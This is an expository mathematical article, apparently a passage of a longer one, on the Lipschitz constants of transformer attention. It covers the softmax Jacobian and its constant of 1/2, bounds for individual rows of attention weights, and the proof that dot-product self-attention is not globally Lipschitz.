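# Lipschitz continuity of attention: how weight norms and input size bound its sensitivity to perturbations

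## What does a Lipschitz constant say about an attention layer?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, uses attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. The network first turns a text or an image into tokens, each a vector of $d$ numbers. An attention layer then replaces each token with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens, with weights computed from the tokens. A small change to one token therefore alters both the vectors being averaged and their weights. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input.

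### The constant over a set and at a point

Let $f$ be a function and $S$ a set of inputs. If some number $K$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y \text{ in } S,$$

then $f$ is Lipschitz continuous on $S$, and the smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant there. The value depends on the set and on the norms, that is, on how one measures the size of a movement. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, illustrate the definition with functions of one variable. The hyperbolic tangent has a finite constant because its slope stays bounded. The exponential has none over the whole real line, since its slope grows without limit, although on inputs up to 1 its constant is $e$. Attention is like the exponential in this respect: the ordinary dot-product form has no finite constant over all inputs, as Kim and colleagues proved,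 but for a fixed number of tokens it acquires one as soon as there is a token radius $R$, an upper limit on the Euclidean norm (the ordinary length) of every token entering the layer.

The Lipschitz constant is the worst-case ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs, so the ratio for any one pair is a lower bound on it. Proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers every pair.

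Near one input $x$, a differentiable function behaves like a linear map. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian $J_f(x)$, which holds the partial derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. The local Lipschitz constant at $x$ is the operator norm of $J_f(x)$: the largest amplification of a very small perturbation there. On an open convex set the two notions meet, and the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the local ones. To see why, walk from $x$ to $y$ in a straight line and add up the small output movements along the way:

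$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J_f\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt.$$

Each step along the line from $x$ to $y$ changes the output by at most the step's length times the largest Jacobian norm on the line, so the total change is at most that norm times $\|y-x\|$. Conversely, the ratio of output change to step length gets arbitrarily close to the supremum of the Jacobian norm for very short steps in the worst direction, taken at inputs where the norm is near its supremum.

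The argument requires the straight line between any two points to stay inside the set. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) states the result for open connected sets, but connectedness is not enough. A counterexample is a flat ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2, cut along one radius, with $f$ the angle measured from the cut. The norm of the gradient never exceeds 1, yet two points on opposite sides of the cut can be arbitrarily close together while their angles differ by almost $2\pi$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) requires the set to be convex. The error doesn't matter for attention, because the set of token sequences within a given radius is convex.

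### The spectral norm and the composition rule

For a linear map $x \mapsto Wx$ the Jacobian is $W$ everywhere. With Euclidean length as the norm, the Lipschitz constant is then the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of $W$, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Consider

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(3,4)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(0,5)$. Both results have length 5, so $W$ stretches both vectors by a factor of 5. It stretches $(1,1)$ more, taking it from length 1.41 to $(3,9)$, of length 9.49, which is a factor of 6.71. It sends $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-1)$, a factor of 2.24. These last two factors are the singular values of $W$, $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, and the larger one, 6.71, is the spectral norm. For large matrices, the usual way to find the spectral norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random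 vector by $W^TW$ and rescales it until it settles on the direction of greatest stretch.

When one function follows another, their constants multiply:

$$\|g(h(x))-g(h(y))\|\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|h(x)-h(y)\|\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)\,\|x-y\|.$$

When two functions are summed instead, their constants add. A two-layer network computes $f(x)=M_2\,\mathrm{relu}(M_1x)$, where relu sets negative entries to zero and has constant 1. The composition rule gives $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\|M_2\|_2\|M_1\|_2$, but this bound can be far too high. Suppose $M_1$ stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone, while $M_2$ leaves the first alone and stretches the second by 3. The product of norms is 9, but the network multiplies each positive coordinate by 3, so its true constant is 3. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, attribute the gap to misaligned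 directions. The product is exact only if the direction that one matrix stretches most comes out of the activation aligned with the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In an idealised network with random singular vectors and one dominant singular value per matrix, they find that the product overshoots by a factor of about $\pi$ for every activation layer, or roughly 100 for five linear layers with four activations between them.

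### One attention head

Write the input as a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$. A head has three learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $d_k$ columns each, and $W_V$. From token $i$ it forms a query $W_Q^Tx_i$, and from token $j$ a key $W_K^Tx_j$ and a value $W_V^Tx_j$. The score of the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$:

$$x_i^TA\,x_j, \qquad A=\frac{W_QW_K^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

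Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and the head averages the values with them:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i^TAx_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i^TAx_k}}, \qquad f(X)=PXW_V.$$

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same compact form. This form is useful for bounds because the scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the score matrix $A$. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves $A$ unchanged, and $\|A\|_2$ is at most $\|W_Q\|_2\|W_K\|_2/\sqrt{d_k}$ but can be much smaller.

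The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ is fixed and linear in $x_j$ when $x_i$ is fixed. Any $d\times d$ matrix $A$ defines such a score, and dot-product attention is the case in which $A$ has rank at most $d_k$. In a layer of width 768 with $d_k=64$, a token can move in at least 704 independent directions without changing its query, but scaling every token by 2 quadruples every score.

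In a small example, an attention head receives two tokens, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$, and has $d_k=1$, $W_Q=(1,0)^T$, $W_K=(0,\ln 3)^T$ and the identity as $W_V$. The first token has score 0 with itself and $\ln 3$ with the second, so its attention weights are 1/4 and 3/4 and its output is $(0.25,\,0.75)$. The second token has score 0 with both, so its weights are equal and its output is the average of the two tokens, $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

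Now lengthen $x_2$ by a small amount $t$. If the attention weights stayed fixed, the first output would move by $(0,\,0.75)\,t$. This is the value path, the change due to the averaged values moving. But the score $\ln 3$ also rises, which shifts about $0.206\,t$ of weight from the first token to the second and moves the output by a further $(-0.206,\,0.206)\,t$. This is the score path, the change due to the attention weights moving. The second output moves by $(0,\,0.5)\,t$, through the value path alone. Together, the two outputs move 1.10 times as far as the input. The largest such ratio over all directions is 1.15, the spectral norm of the full $4\times4$ Jacobian, and this is the local Lipschitz constant at $X$.

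A practical layer runs $H$ heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices, joins their outputs, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Luo and colleagues show that the squares of the constants add when outputs are joined, so heads with constants $K_1,\dots,K_H$ give a layer with constant at most $\|W_O\|_2\sqrt{K_1^2+\dots+K_H^2}$. With twelve equal heads, the square root is about 3.5 times the constant of one head. Yudin and colleagues use the plain sum over heads, which is simpler but gives a factor of 12. Text-generating models also apply a mask, so that token $i$ averages only over tokens $1$ to $i$.

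### Self-attention and attention to fixed keys

All of this concerns self-attention, in which queries, keys and values come from the same $X$. Cross-attention takes the queries from $X$ and the keys and values from a second sequence $Y$, such as the text prompt of an image model. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) expresses self-attention as $H(X,X)$, where $H(X,Y)$ is cross-attention.

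The difference strongly affects sensitivity. If $Y$ stays fixed, the values don't change, and each score $x_i^TAy_j$ is linear in $x_i$, the only input that changes. The layer then has a finite Lipschitz constant over all queries, because the keys and values have a fixed size and softmax itself has a finite constant. In self-attention, the same perturbation changes the queries, keys and values. The bounds in *ROAD* (2026) reflect this difference for a transformer head that reads image patches at a fixed text prompt and uses cosine attention, a variant with normalised queries and keys. The cross-attention factor grows with the square root of the number of text tokens and with the norm of the value matrix that the prompt produces. The self-attention factor contains an additional term of the kind that changing values contribute.

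A guarantee for changes to the query does not carry over to changes to the context, or vice versa. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) design a modified attention layer whose Lipschitz constant with respect to the query is 1 for every fixed context. With respect to the context, they prove only that a finite constant exists, and it depends on which inputs are permitted.

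### Two sizes for one perturbation

Suppose a perturbation moves token $i$ by a vector $\delta_i$. The Frobenius norm sums over all tokens, and the largest-token norm looks only at the token that moves most:

$$\|\Delta\|_F=\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2+\dots+\|\delta_n\|^2}, \qquad \|\Delta\|_{\max}=\max_i\|\delta_i\|.$$

If one of 100 tokens moves by 1 and the rest stay put, the Frobenius norm and the largest-token norm of the perturbation both equal 1. If all 100 move by 0.1, the Frobenius norm is still 1, but the largest-token norm is 0.1. Which norm suits a problem depends on the kind of perturbation. Faint noise over a whole image is small in the largest-token norm, but replacing a single word is not small in either norm.

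The amplification of 1.10 in the two-token example was measured in the Frobenius norm. In the largest-token norm, the same nudge has an amplification of 0.98, so it shrinks instead of growing. The Frobenius norm lies between the largest-token norm and $\sqrt n$ times that norm, and converting a constant from one to the other can increase it by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is 32 for 1,024 tokens. Published bounds can therefore be compared only after checking which norm each one uses. Castin and colleagues use the Frobenius norm. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest-token norm with each token's length divided by $\sqrt d$, as defined in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024). This rescaling cancels when input and output tokens have the same width.

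### Uses of the constant, and the cost of computing it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model err. A small Lipschitz constant limits the effect of any such alteration, however it was found, and so provides the basis for certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation below a stated size changes the model's decision. Newhouse and colleagues connect sudden instabilities in large training runs with attention scores that grow too large, and suggest that enforcing a Lipschitz bound might remove the cause directly. Kim and colleagues wanted networks that can be run backwards, built from blocks of the form $y=x+f(x)$. If $\mathrm{Lip}(f)<1$, repeatedly replacing $x$ by $y-f(x)$ converges to the one input that produced $y$, because each round multiplies the error by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. If $\mathrm{Lip}(f)=0.9$, at most about half a percent of the initial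 error remains after fifty rounds.

The local constant at a single input can be computed with the power method, which works on a Jacobian as on any other matrix. The constant over a set is harder to compute because it involves a search over all inputs in the set. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no algorithm handles every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem is hard because each hidden unit is either on or off, and every pattern of on and off units gives a different Jacobian. A network with 100 hidden units can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns.

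Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, ruled out efficient close approximation in two other common norms, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. For three-layer networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that approximation within any factor is NP-hard, and *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends hardness to networks whose output is a convex function of the input. These worst-case theorems about ReLU networks do not settle how hard the problem is for a single attention layer, but a transformer also contains feed-forward layers of this general type.

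Researchers therefore use upper bounds, which are safer than estimates that may be too low because an overestimate still gives a valid limit on how far the output can move. They usually bound each component, then multiply or add the bounds according to the composition rule. This is easy for feed-forward networks because each linear map and each common activation has a known exact constant. Attention has no such known constant, as Castin and colleagues point out, because $X$ appears both in the values and, through the softmax, in the weights that multiply them.

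## How sensitive is the softmax inside attention?

Softmax maps a row of scores $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ to a row of attention weights $p=(p_1,\dots,p_n)$. Its Lipschitz constant over all inputs is exactly 1/2 in the Euclidean norm, although many papers use 1.

### The Jacobian as a covariance

The quickest derivation starts from the logarithm of a weight, $\log p_i = s_i-\log\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Its derivative with respect to $s_j$ is $\delta_{ij}-p_j$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $p_i$ gives

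$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j}=p_i(\delta_{ij}-p_j), \qquad J=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^T.$$

Gao and Pavel (2017) show in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* that softmax is the gradient of the function $\log\sum_k e^{s_k}$, which leads to the same matrix. $J$ is symmetric because it is the matrix of second derivatives of this function.

If the scores change by small amounts $u_1,\dots,u_n$, weight $i$ changes by $p_i(u_i-\bar u)$, where $\bar u=\sum_k p_ku_k$ is the weighted average of the score changes. A token gains weight only if its score change exceeds this average, and raising every score equally has no effect on the weights.

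Now imagine drawing one token at random with probabilities $p$. The score change of the drawn token is a random quantity, with variance

$$\sum_i p_iu_i^2-\bar u^2=u^TJu.$$

So $J$ is a covariance matrix. The head's output moves through the score path by the sum over tokens $i$ of $p_i(u_i-\bar u)$ times the value of token $i$, which is the covariance between score changes and values. The score path therefore contributes nothing if all the values are equal or one token holds all the weight. In the earlier two-token example, the shift of $0.206\,t$ in the weights is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34\cdot t\ln 3$.

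### Why the constant is 1/2

Since $J$ is symmetric and variances are never negative, its spectral norm is the largest variance $u^TJu$ over unit vectors $u$. Values that span an interval of length $L$ have variance at most $L^2/4$, because none lies further than $L/2$ from the midpoint. Any two entries $a$ and $b$ of a unit vector satisfy $(a-b)^2\le2(a^2+b^2)\le2$, so the entries span at most $\sqrt2$ and the spectral norm is at most 1/2. Equality holds only when two tokens have half the weight each and the perturbation raises one score while lowering the other by the same amount.

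With more than two tokens, softmax can get arbitrarily close to this case, the row $(1/2,1/2,0,\dots,0)$, but cannot reach it because every token gets a positive weight. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) corrects an earlier argument by Yudin and colleagues that evaluated the Jacobian at this row. The Lipschitz constant is still $1/2$, since a supremum need not be attained. In Nair's numerical example, two of ten scores are 0 and the other eight are $-20$, and a perturbation of size $10^{-4}$ in the worst direction gives a ratio of output change to input change of 0.49999995.

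The older constant of 1 comes from a proof by Gao and Pavel that also begins with the variance. They drop the term $\bar u^2$, leaving $\sum_i p_iu_i^2$, which is at most the largest weight times $\|u\|^2$. The largest weight can be arbitrarily close to 1, so they obtain 1. But their bound approaches 1 only when one token holds nearly all the weight, and softmax is least sensitive on those rows because the dropped term cancels almost all of the sum.

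Nair lists nine works from 2017 to 2024 that assume a Lipschitz constant of 1, and one from 2022 that reports 1/4. No single entry of $J$ can exceed 1/4, but the norm of the matrix can be 1/2.

Nair's own proof covers a whole family of norms at once. The $\ell_r$ norm of a vector is $(\sum_i|u_i|^r)^{1/r}$, so $r=2$ gives Euclidean length, $r=1$ the sum of absolute entries and $r=\infty$ the largest absolute entry. In row $i$ of $J$ the absolute entries add up to

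$$p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}p_ip_j=2p_i(1-p_i)\le\tfrac12.$$

The largest such sum is the operator norm of $J$ for $r=\infty$ and, because $J$ is symmetric, also for $r=1$. The interpolation inequality $\|J\|_r\le\|J\|_1^{1/r}\|J\|_\infty^{1-1/r}$ extends the bound of 1/2 to every $r$ in between. Unlike in the Euclidean case, softmax attains the bound for $r=1$ and $r=\infty$ whenever some token holds exactly half the weight, however the rest is spread.

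Nair also tested the constant on real attention scores from two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B. He perturbed the scores at random and computed the ratio of the change in the attention weights to the change in the scores. The largest ratios on one set of 100 prompts were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, and no ratio exceeded 1/2. Because these are maxima over a very large number of rows, they show that nearly worst-case rows occur in trained models, but not that such rows are common.

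### Temperature

Many applications divide the scores by a temperature $\tau$ before applying softmax. By the chain rule, the Jacobian becomes $(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^T)/\tau$ and the Lipschitz constant becomes $1/(2\tau)$. As Gao and Pavel describe, a very high temperature makes the weights nearly uniform, while a very low one gives almost all the weight to the highest score, provided the scores are not too close. In attention, dividing by $\tau$ replaces the score matrix $A$ with $A/\tau$. The usual factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ is a temperature of $\sqrt{d_k}$ applied to the raw dot products.

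A lower temperature always raises the softmax's Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but it can lower the sensitivity at a particular row of scores. For example, with scores of 1 and 0 and $\tau=1$, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the local Lipschitz constant is 0.39. At $\tau=0.1$, the constant over all inputs is 5, but the local constant at these scores is only 0.0009 because the first token already has 99.995% of the weight. The local constant reaches 5 where the two scores are equal, so lowering the temperature concentrates the sensitivity near equal scores.

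There can still be good reasons to lower the softmax temperature. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) propose adapting the temperature at inference time to make attention sharper. Their motive is a proof that learned attention must spread out as the number of items grows, even for a task as simple as finding the largest item. Halving the temperature to counter this spreading doubles the Lipschitz constant of softmax.

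Whether the Lipschitz constant of softmax is taken as 1 or 1/2 matters most in systems that feed the output of softmax back into its input, such as models of players who keep adjusting to one another. If one pass through the loop shrinks the distance between any two inputs, the system has exactly one equilibrium. The older constant of 1 guarantees that softmax itself shrinks distances only when $\tau>1$, while Nair's constant of 1/2 extends the guarantee to $\tau>1/2$. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves that the classical analysis, which treats softmax as a unit-scale response, misses a stable regime.

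### Bounds for a given row of weights

At most rows, softmax is less sensitive than 1/2. The power method gives the exact local value $\|J\|_2$ for any row, but a formula is cheaper and shows what the value depends on. Number the weights so that $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots\ge p_n$, and set $\tau=1$. Three upper bounds are then available:

$$\|J\|_2\le p_1, \qquad \|J\|_2\le 2p_1(1-p_1), \qquad \|J\|_2\le p_1(1-p_1+p_2).$$

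Gao and Pavel's argument gives the bound $p_1$ if one keeps the largest weight instead of replacing it by 1. The bound $2p_1(1-p_1)$ is Nair's largest row sum. Yudin and colleagues proved the bound with $p_2$, which is never larger than the other two because $p_2\le p_1$ and $p_2\le 1-p_1$.

Their proof examines the score change $y$ that softmax amplifies most, an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\alpha=\|J\|_2$. Written out for one entry, the eigenvector equation is

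$$(p_i-\alpha)\,y_i=\langle p,y\rangle\,p_i.$$

Summing the equations over all $i$ shows that the entries of $y$ sum to zero. A classical eigenvalue theorem places $\alpha$ between $p_2$ and $p_1$, so, leaving ties aside, $p_i-\alpha$ is positive for the first token and negative for the others. The worst perturbation therefore moves the top token's score in one direction and all other scores in the opposite direction. If we choose the sign of $y$ so that $y_1>0$, the negative entries sum to $-y_1$, and each has a weight of at most $p_2$ in $\langle p,y\rangle$. Hence $\langle p,y\rangle\ge(p_1-p_2)\,y_1$, and the equation for the first token gives $\alpha\le p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$.

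For the row $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$, the exact norm is 0.388. Yudin and colleagues' bound gives 0.4, and the other two bounds both give 0.5. The second-largest weight, here 0.3, is a lower bound on the norm.

Yudin and colleagues compared the three formulas on attention rows from ViT-L, a vision transformer from 2021, processing ImageNet photographs. Averaged over heads, layers and samples, their own bound exceeded the true value by 3.5%, Nair's by 85% and the largest weight alone by 2,019%.

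Most of these errors follow from the formulas. The largest weight is a poor estimate on concentrated rows. For $(0.99,\,0.01)$ it gives 0.99 when the true norm is 0.0198, a relative error of 49, and a modest share of such rows is enough to produce a huge average. Nair's bound is nearly twice the true norm when every weight is small, so its average error of 0.85 suggests that ViT-L spread its attention widely in most rows. Nair's expression is also the exact norm for $r=1$ and $r=\infty$, so part of the error comes from using one formula for every norm.

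The largest of these row norms appears in the bound Yudin and colleagues derive for a whole head. It also limits the gradients that reach $W_Q$ and $W_K$ during training. Those gradients can fade when all rows are close to one-hot (one token holds all the weight) or all are close to uniform. The one-hot case is more severe because the norm falls to 0, compared with $1/n$ for a uniform row.

### The largest score change and the total weight moved

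All the norms so far measure scores and weights in the same way. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures a score change by its largest entry and the resulting weight change by the sum of its absolute entries. The operator norm then has an exact expression:

$$\|J\|_{\infty\to1}=\frac{\theta(p)}{\tau}, \qquad \theta(p)=4\max_S\,p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big).$$

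Here $S$ ranges over all sets of tokens and $p(S)$ is the total weight in $S$. The sum counts any weight that moves twice, once at the token that loses it and once at the token that gains it, so the amount that moves is half the sum.

The proof again takes $\tau=1$ and considers score changes with every entry between $-1$ and $1$. The total weight change is a convex function of the score change, so it is largest at a corner of this cube, where every score moves by exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Let $S$ be the set of tokens whose scores go up. The average score change, weighted by $p$, is $2p(S)-1$, so each token in $S$ gains $2p_i(1-p(S))$ in weight and each token outside loses $2p_i\,p(S)$. Both groups contribute $2p(S)(1-p(S))$ to the total weight change, which is therefore $4p(S)(1-p(S))$, and the maximum over $S$ gives the result. Emadi checked the identity by exhaustive enumeration on 500 random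 score vectors at each of two lengths, 8 and 16, and it held to within a relative error of $10^{-13}$.

The factor $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 when some set of tokens holds exactly half the weight. It depends on how evenly the row's weight can be divided between two groups of tokens, not on how concentrated that weight is. The row $(0.4,\,0.1,\,0.4,\,0.1)$ is more concentrated than a uniform row of four, yet both have $\theta=1$.

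Finding the best split is a form of the partition problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Dividing each number by the total turns the list into a row of weights, and $\theta=1$ if and only if an equal split exists. Since the partition problem is NP-complete, computing $\theta$ exactly is NP-hard.

In practice this difficulty matters little. If the largest weight $p_1$ is at least 1/2, the best split separates that token from all the others, and $\theta=4p_1(1-p_1)$ exactly. Otherwise, if we add the weights one at a time until the sum passes 1/2, either that sum or the one before it lies within $p_1/2$ of 1/2. This gives $\theta\ge1-p_1^2$, and since $p_1<1/2$, $\theta$ lies between 3/4 and 1. Any split also gives a lower bound on $\theta$, and Emadi uses greedy splits to track $\theta$ in long rows during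 training.

### Two norms, two answers

The table compares both norms at $\tau=1$ for four rows. The one-hot row is a limiting case, except at the first position of a masked text model, where the token can attend only to itself, so its weight is exactly 1.

| Row of weights | Exact spectral norm | Bound of Yudin and colleagues | Nair's bound | Largest weight | $\theta(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
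| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1/2,\,1/2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $(0.9,\,0.1)$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Uniform over 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.01 | 1 |

For two tokens, $\theta$ is twice the spectral norm. The uniform row is almost insensitive in the spectral norm but as sensitive as a row can be in Emadi's norm.

A single perturbation shows that both figures are correct. If 50 of the 100 scores rise by 0.01 and the other 50 fall by 0.01, each weight changes by 0.0001 to first order. The score change has Euclidean length $0.01\times\sqrt{100}=0.1$ and the weight change has length 0.001, a ratio of 1/100. Emadi's measure instead compares the largest score change, 0.01, with the sum of the absolute weight changes, $100\times0.0001=0.01$, which gives a ratio of 1. The ratios differ by a factor of $n$ because, for this perturbation, the largest score change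 is the Euclidean length divided by $\sqrt n$, and the sum of the absolute weight changes is the Euclidean length multiplied by $\sqrt n$. In general $\|J\|_2\le\theta(p)\le n\,\|J\|_2$, and a uniform row with an even number of tokens reaches the upper limit.

The effect on the head's output depends on which scores move. Suppose the values are single numbers, $+1$ for the first 50 tokens and $-1$ for the rest, so the uniform average is 0. The perturbation above raises the first 50 scores by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01, which moves the output to 0.01. If only one score rises by 0.01, the output moves by 0.0001. Changing one key alters only one score in each row, and in a uniform row the effect of that score on the output shrinks as $n$ grows, whereas changing a query can alter every score in its row at once. If token norms are bounded and the score matrix is fixed, the change in each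 score has a bound that does not depend on $n$, but the Euclidean length of the whole row's change can grow like $\sqrt n$. Emadi's norm therefore suits query changes better, and a small spectral norm does not by itself guarantee that a long uniform row is insensitive to perturbations.

Both norms still allow the scores to change in any pattern, but attention can restrict them further. With the keys fixed, every score in a row is a linear function of the same query, which has $d_k$ coordinates. If $d_k=64$ and the row has 100 tokens, the possible score changes span at most 64 of the 100 dimensions, so they may not include the split that attains $\theta$.

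## Why does dot-product attention have no Lipschitz constant over all inputs?

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It can magnify a perturbation by an arbitrarily large factor, in the Euclidean norm and in every other $\ell_r$ norm. This is true even though softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and the output of an attention head is an average of the values, so it stays within the region they span.

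Softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 limits how fast attention weights change with scores, but the composition rule also requires a constant for the step from tokens to scores. That step has none over all inputs, because a score is a product of two tokens and its slope grows as the tokens grow. The head's output stays within the region spanned by the values, but that region also grows with the tokens, so the output can still move a long way inside it.

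### The derivative at a token of zero

Suppose each token is a single number, tokens $i$ and $j$ have the score $a\,x_ix_j$ with $a\neq0$, and $W_V=1$. Output $i$ is then $f_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j$. Let $x_i$ change by a small amount $t$.

The value of token $i$ moves by $t$, which adds $P_{ii}\,t$ to the output. Each score in row $i$ also moves, by $a\,x_j\,t$, because $x_i$ is the query in all of them. The score path contributes the covariance between score changes and values. Here the score changes are proportional to the values, so the covariance is $a\,t$ times the variance of the tokens under the weights of row $i$, written $\mathrm{Var}_i$. Finally, $x_i$ enters its own score twice, as query and as key, which adds $a\,P_{ii}\,x_i(x_i-m_i)\,t$, where $m_i$ is the weighted average of the tokens. Altogether,

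$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}_i+a\,P_{ii}\,x_i(x_i-m_i)+P_{ii}.$$

Kim and colleagues evaluate this derivative at $x_i=0$. Every score in row $i$ is then 0 whatever the other tokens are, so all $n$ weights equal $1/n$. The middle term vanishes, leaving

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\frac1n.$$

With at least two tokens, the variance can be as large as we like, which makes an entry of the Jacobian unbounded. The Jacobian's norm is then unbounded too, so dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

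The proof works because it computes a derivative exactly. Luo and colleagues explain the result by saying that the known upper bound grows with the input norm, but that alone would not prove it, because the bound might be loose.

### Three tokens

For example, the sequence $(0,\,R,\,-R)$ with $a=1$ has variance $2R^2/3$, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is $(2R^2+1)/3$. This is 1 at $R=1$, 67 at $R=10$ and 6,667 at $R=100$.

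A small finite movement can also change the output greatly. At $R=100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its scores with the other two tokens from 0 to $1$ and $-1$. Its weights change from a third each to about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and its output changes from 0 to 57.5. The other two outputs hardly change, because tokens of size 100 put almost all their weight on themselves.

For large $R$, moving the first token by $1/R$ changes the two scores by about 1 in opposite directions, which moves the output by about $0.575R$. The ratio of the two movements is about $0.575R^2$. The output is an average of the values, so it stays within their range, but as $R$ grows, that range widens and a smaller movement of the token moves the output farther.

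More tokens make the example slightly worse. With one token at 0 and the others split evenly between $R$ and $-R$, the variance is $R^2(n-1)/n$, which approaches $R^2$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. Castin and colleagues numerically computed the local Lipschitz constant for a configuration of this kind and found that its square root rises linearly with $R$.

### Wider tokens, masks and biases

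For tokens of any width, Castin and colleagues give the full Jacobian. If token $j$ moves by a small vector $\delta_j$, output $i$ moves by

$$W_V^T\Big[\sum_jP_{ij}\,\delta_j+C_iA^T\delta_i+\sum_jP_{ij}\,(x_j-m_i)\,x_i^TA\,\delta_j\Big],$$

where $m_i$ is again the average of the tokens under the weights of row $i$ and $C_i$ is their covariance matrix. The sum $\sum_jP_{ij}\delta_j$ is the value path. The term with $C_i$ is the effect of moving the query, and the remaining sum is the effect of moving the keys.

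The same proof works with the sequence $0,\,Rv,\,-Rv$ for a unit vector $v$. At the zero token, the query term has norm $\tfrac23R^2\,\|W_V^Tv\|\,\|Av\|$, which grows without limit as $R$ increases if neither $A$ nor $W_V^T$ sends $v$ to zero. Such a $v$ exists whenever both matrices are non-zero. Kim and colleagues require $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to be non-zero, but that is not quite enough, because the product of two non-zero matrices can be zero. They extend the theorem to several heads because the layer's output is a linear combination of the heads. This argument works unless the heads cancel, as two identical heads with opposite output weights would, though trained weights are unlikely to do so exactly.

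A mask that hides later tokens makes no difference. We can put the zero token last, where it attends to everything.

Adding bias terms doesn't make attention Lipschitz either. Some models compute the query as $W_Q^Tx_i+b_Q$ and the key as $W_K^Tx_j+b_K$, so a zero token no longer produces a zero query. But if $W_Q$ has full rank, some other token satisfies $W_Q^Tx_i=-b_Q$ and does produce one, and Kim and colleagues repeat the argument there. Castin and colleagues point out that the key bias has no effect, since it adds the same amount to every score in a row. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the dot product in the score with a distance.

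### Fixing the keys and values

The trouble disappears if only the query moves. Write the fixed keys as the rows of a matrix $K$ and the fixed values as the rows of $V$. For a query $q$ with attention weights $p$, *Echo* (2026), a paper on a form of associative recall that needs no store of past keys and values, derives the Jacobian

$$J(q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,V^T\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^T\big)K.$$

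This is the covariance between values and keys under the weights $p$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The query appears in it only through the weights, and a covariance has a ceiling that holds for all weights. Points inside a ball of radius $r$ have variance at most $r^2$ in any direction, wherever the ball's centre lies. So if the keys fit in a ball of radius $r_K$ and the values in a ball of radius $r_V$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

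$$\|J(q)\|_2\le\frac{r_K\,r_V}{\sqrt{d_k}}\quad\text{for every query } q.$$

The bound depends on how spread out the keys and values are, not on how far they lie from the origin. *Measure Neural Mappings* (Baptista, Calvello and colleagues, 2026) proves a version in terms of the tokens. If the tokens that supply the keys and values have norm at most $R$, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the query is at most $R^2\|A\|_2\|W_V\|_2$. An earlier estimate in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) divides by the smallest exponentiated score, so for dot-product scores it grows exponentially in $R^2$.

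The bound of Baptista and colleagues is attainable. Fix two tokens at $R$ and $-R$, take $a=1$, and let a separate number $q$ be the query. The scores are $Rq$ and $-Rq$, and the output is

$$R\,\tanh(Rq).$$

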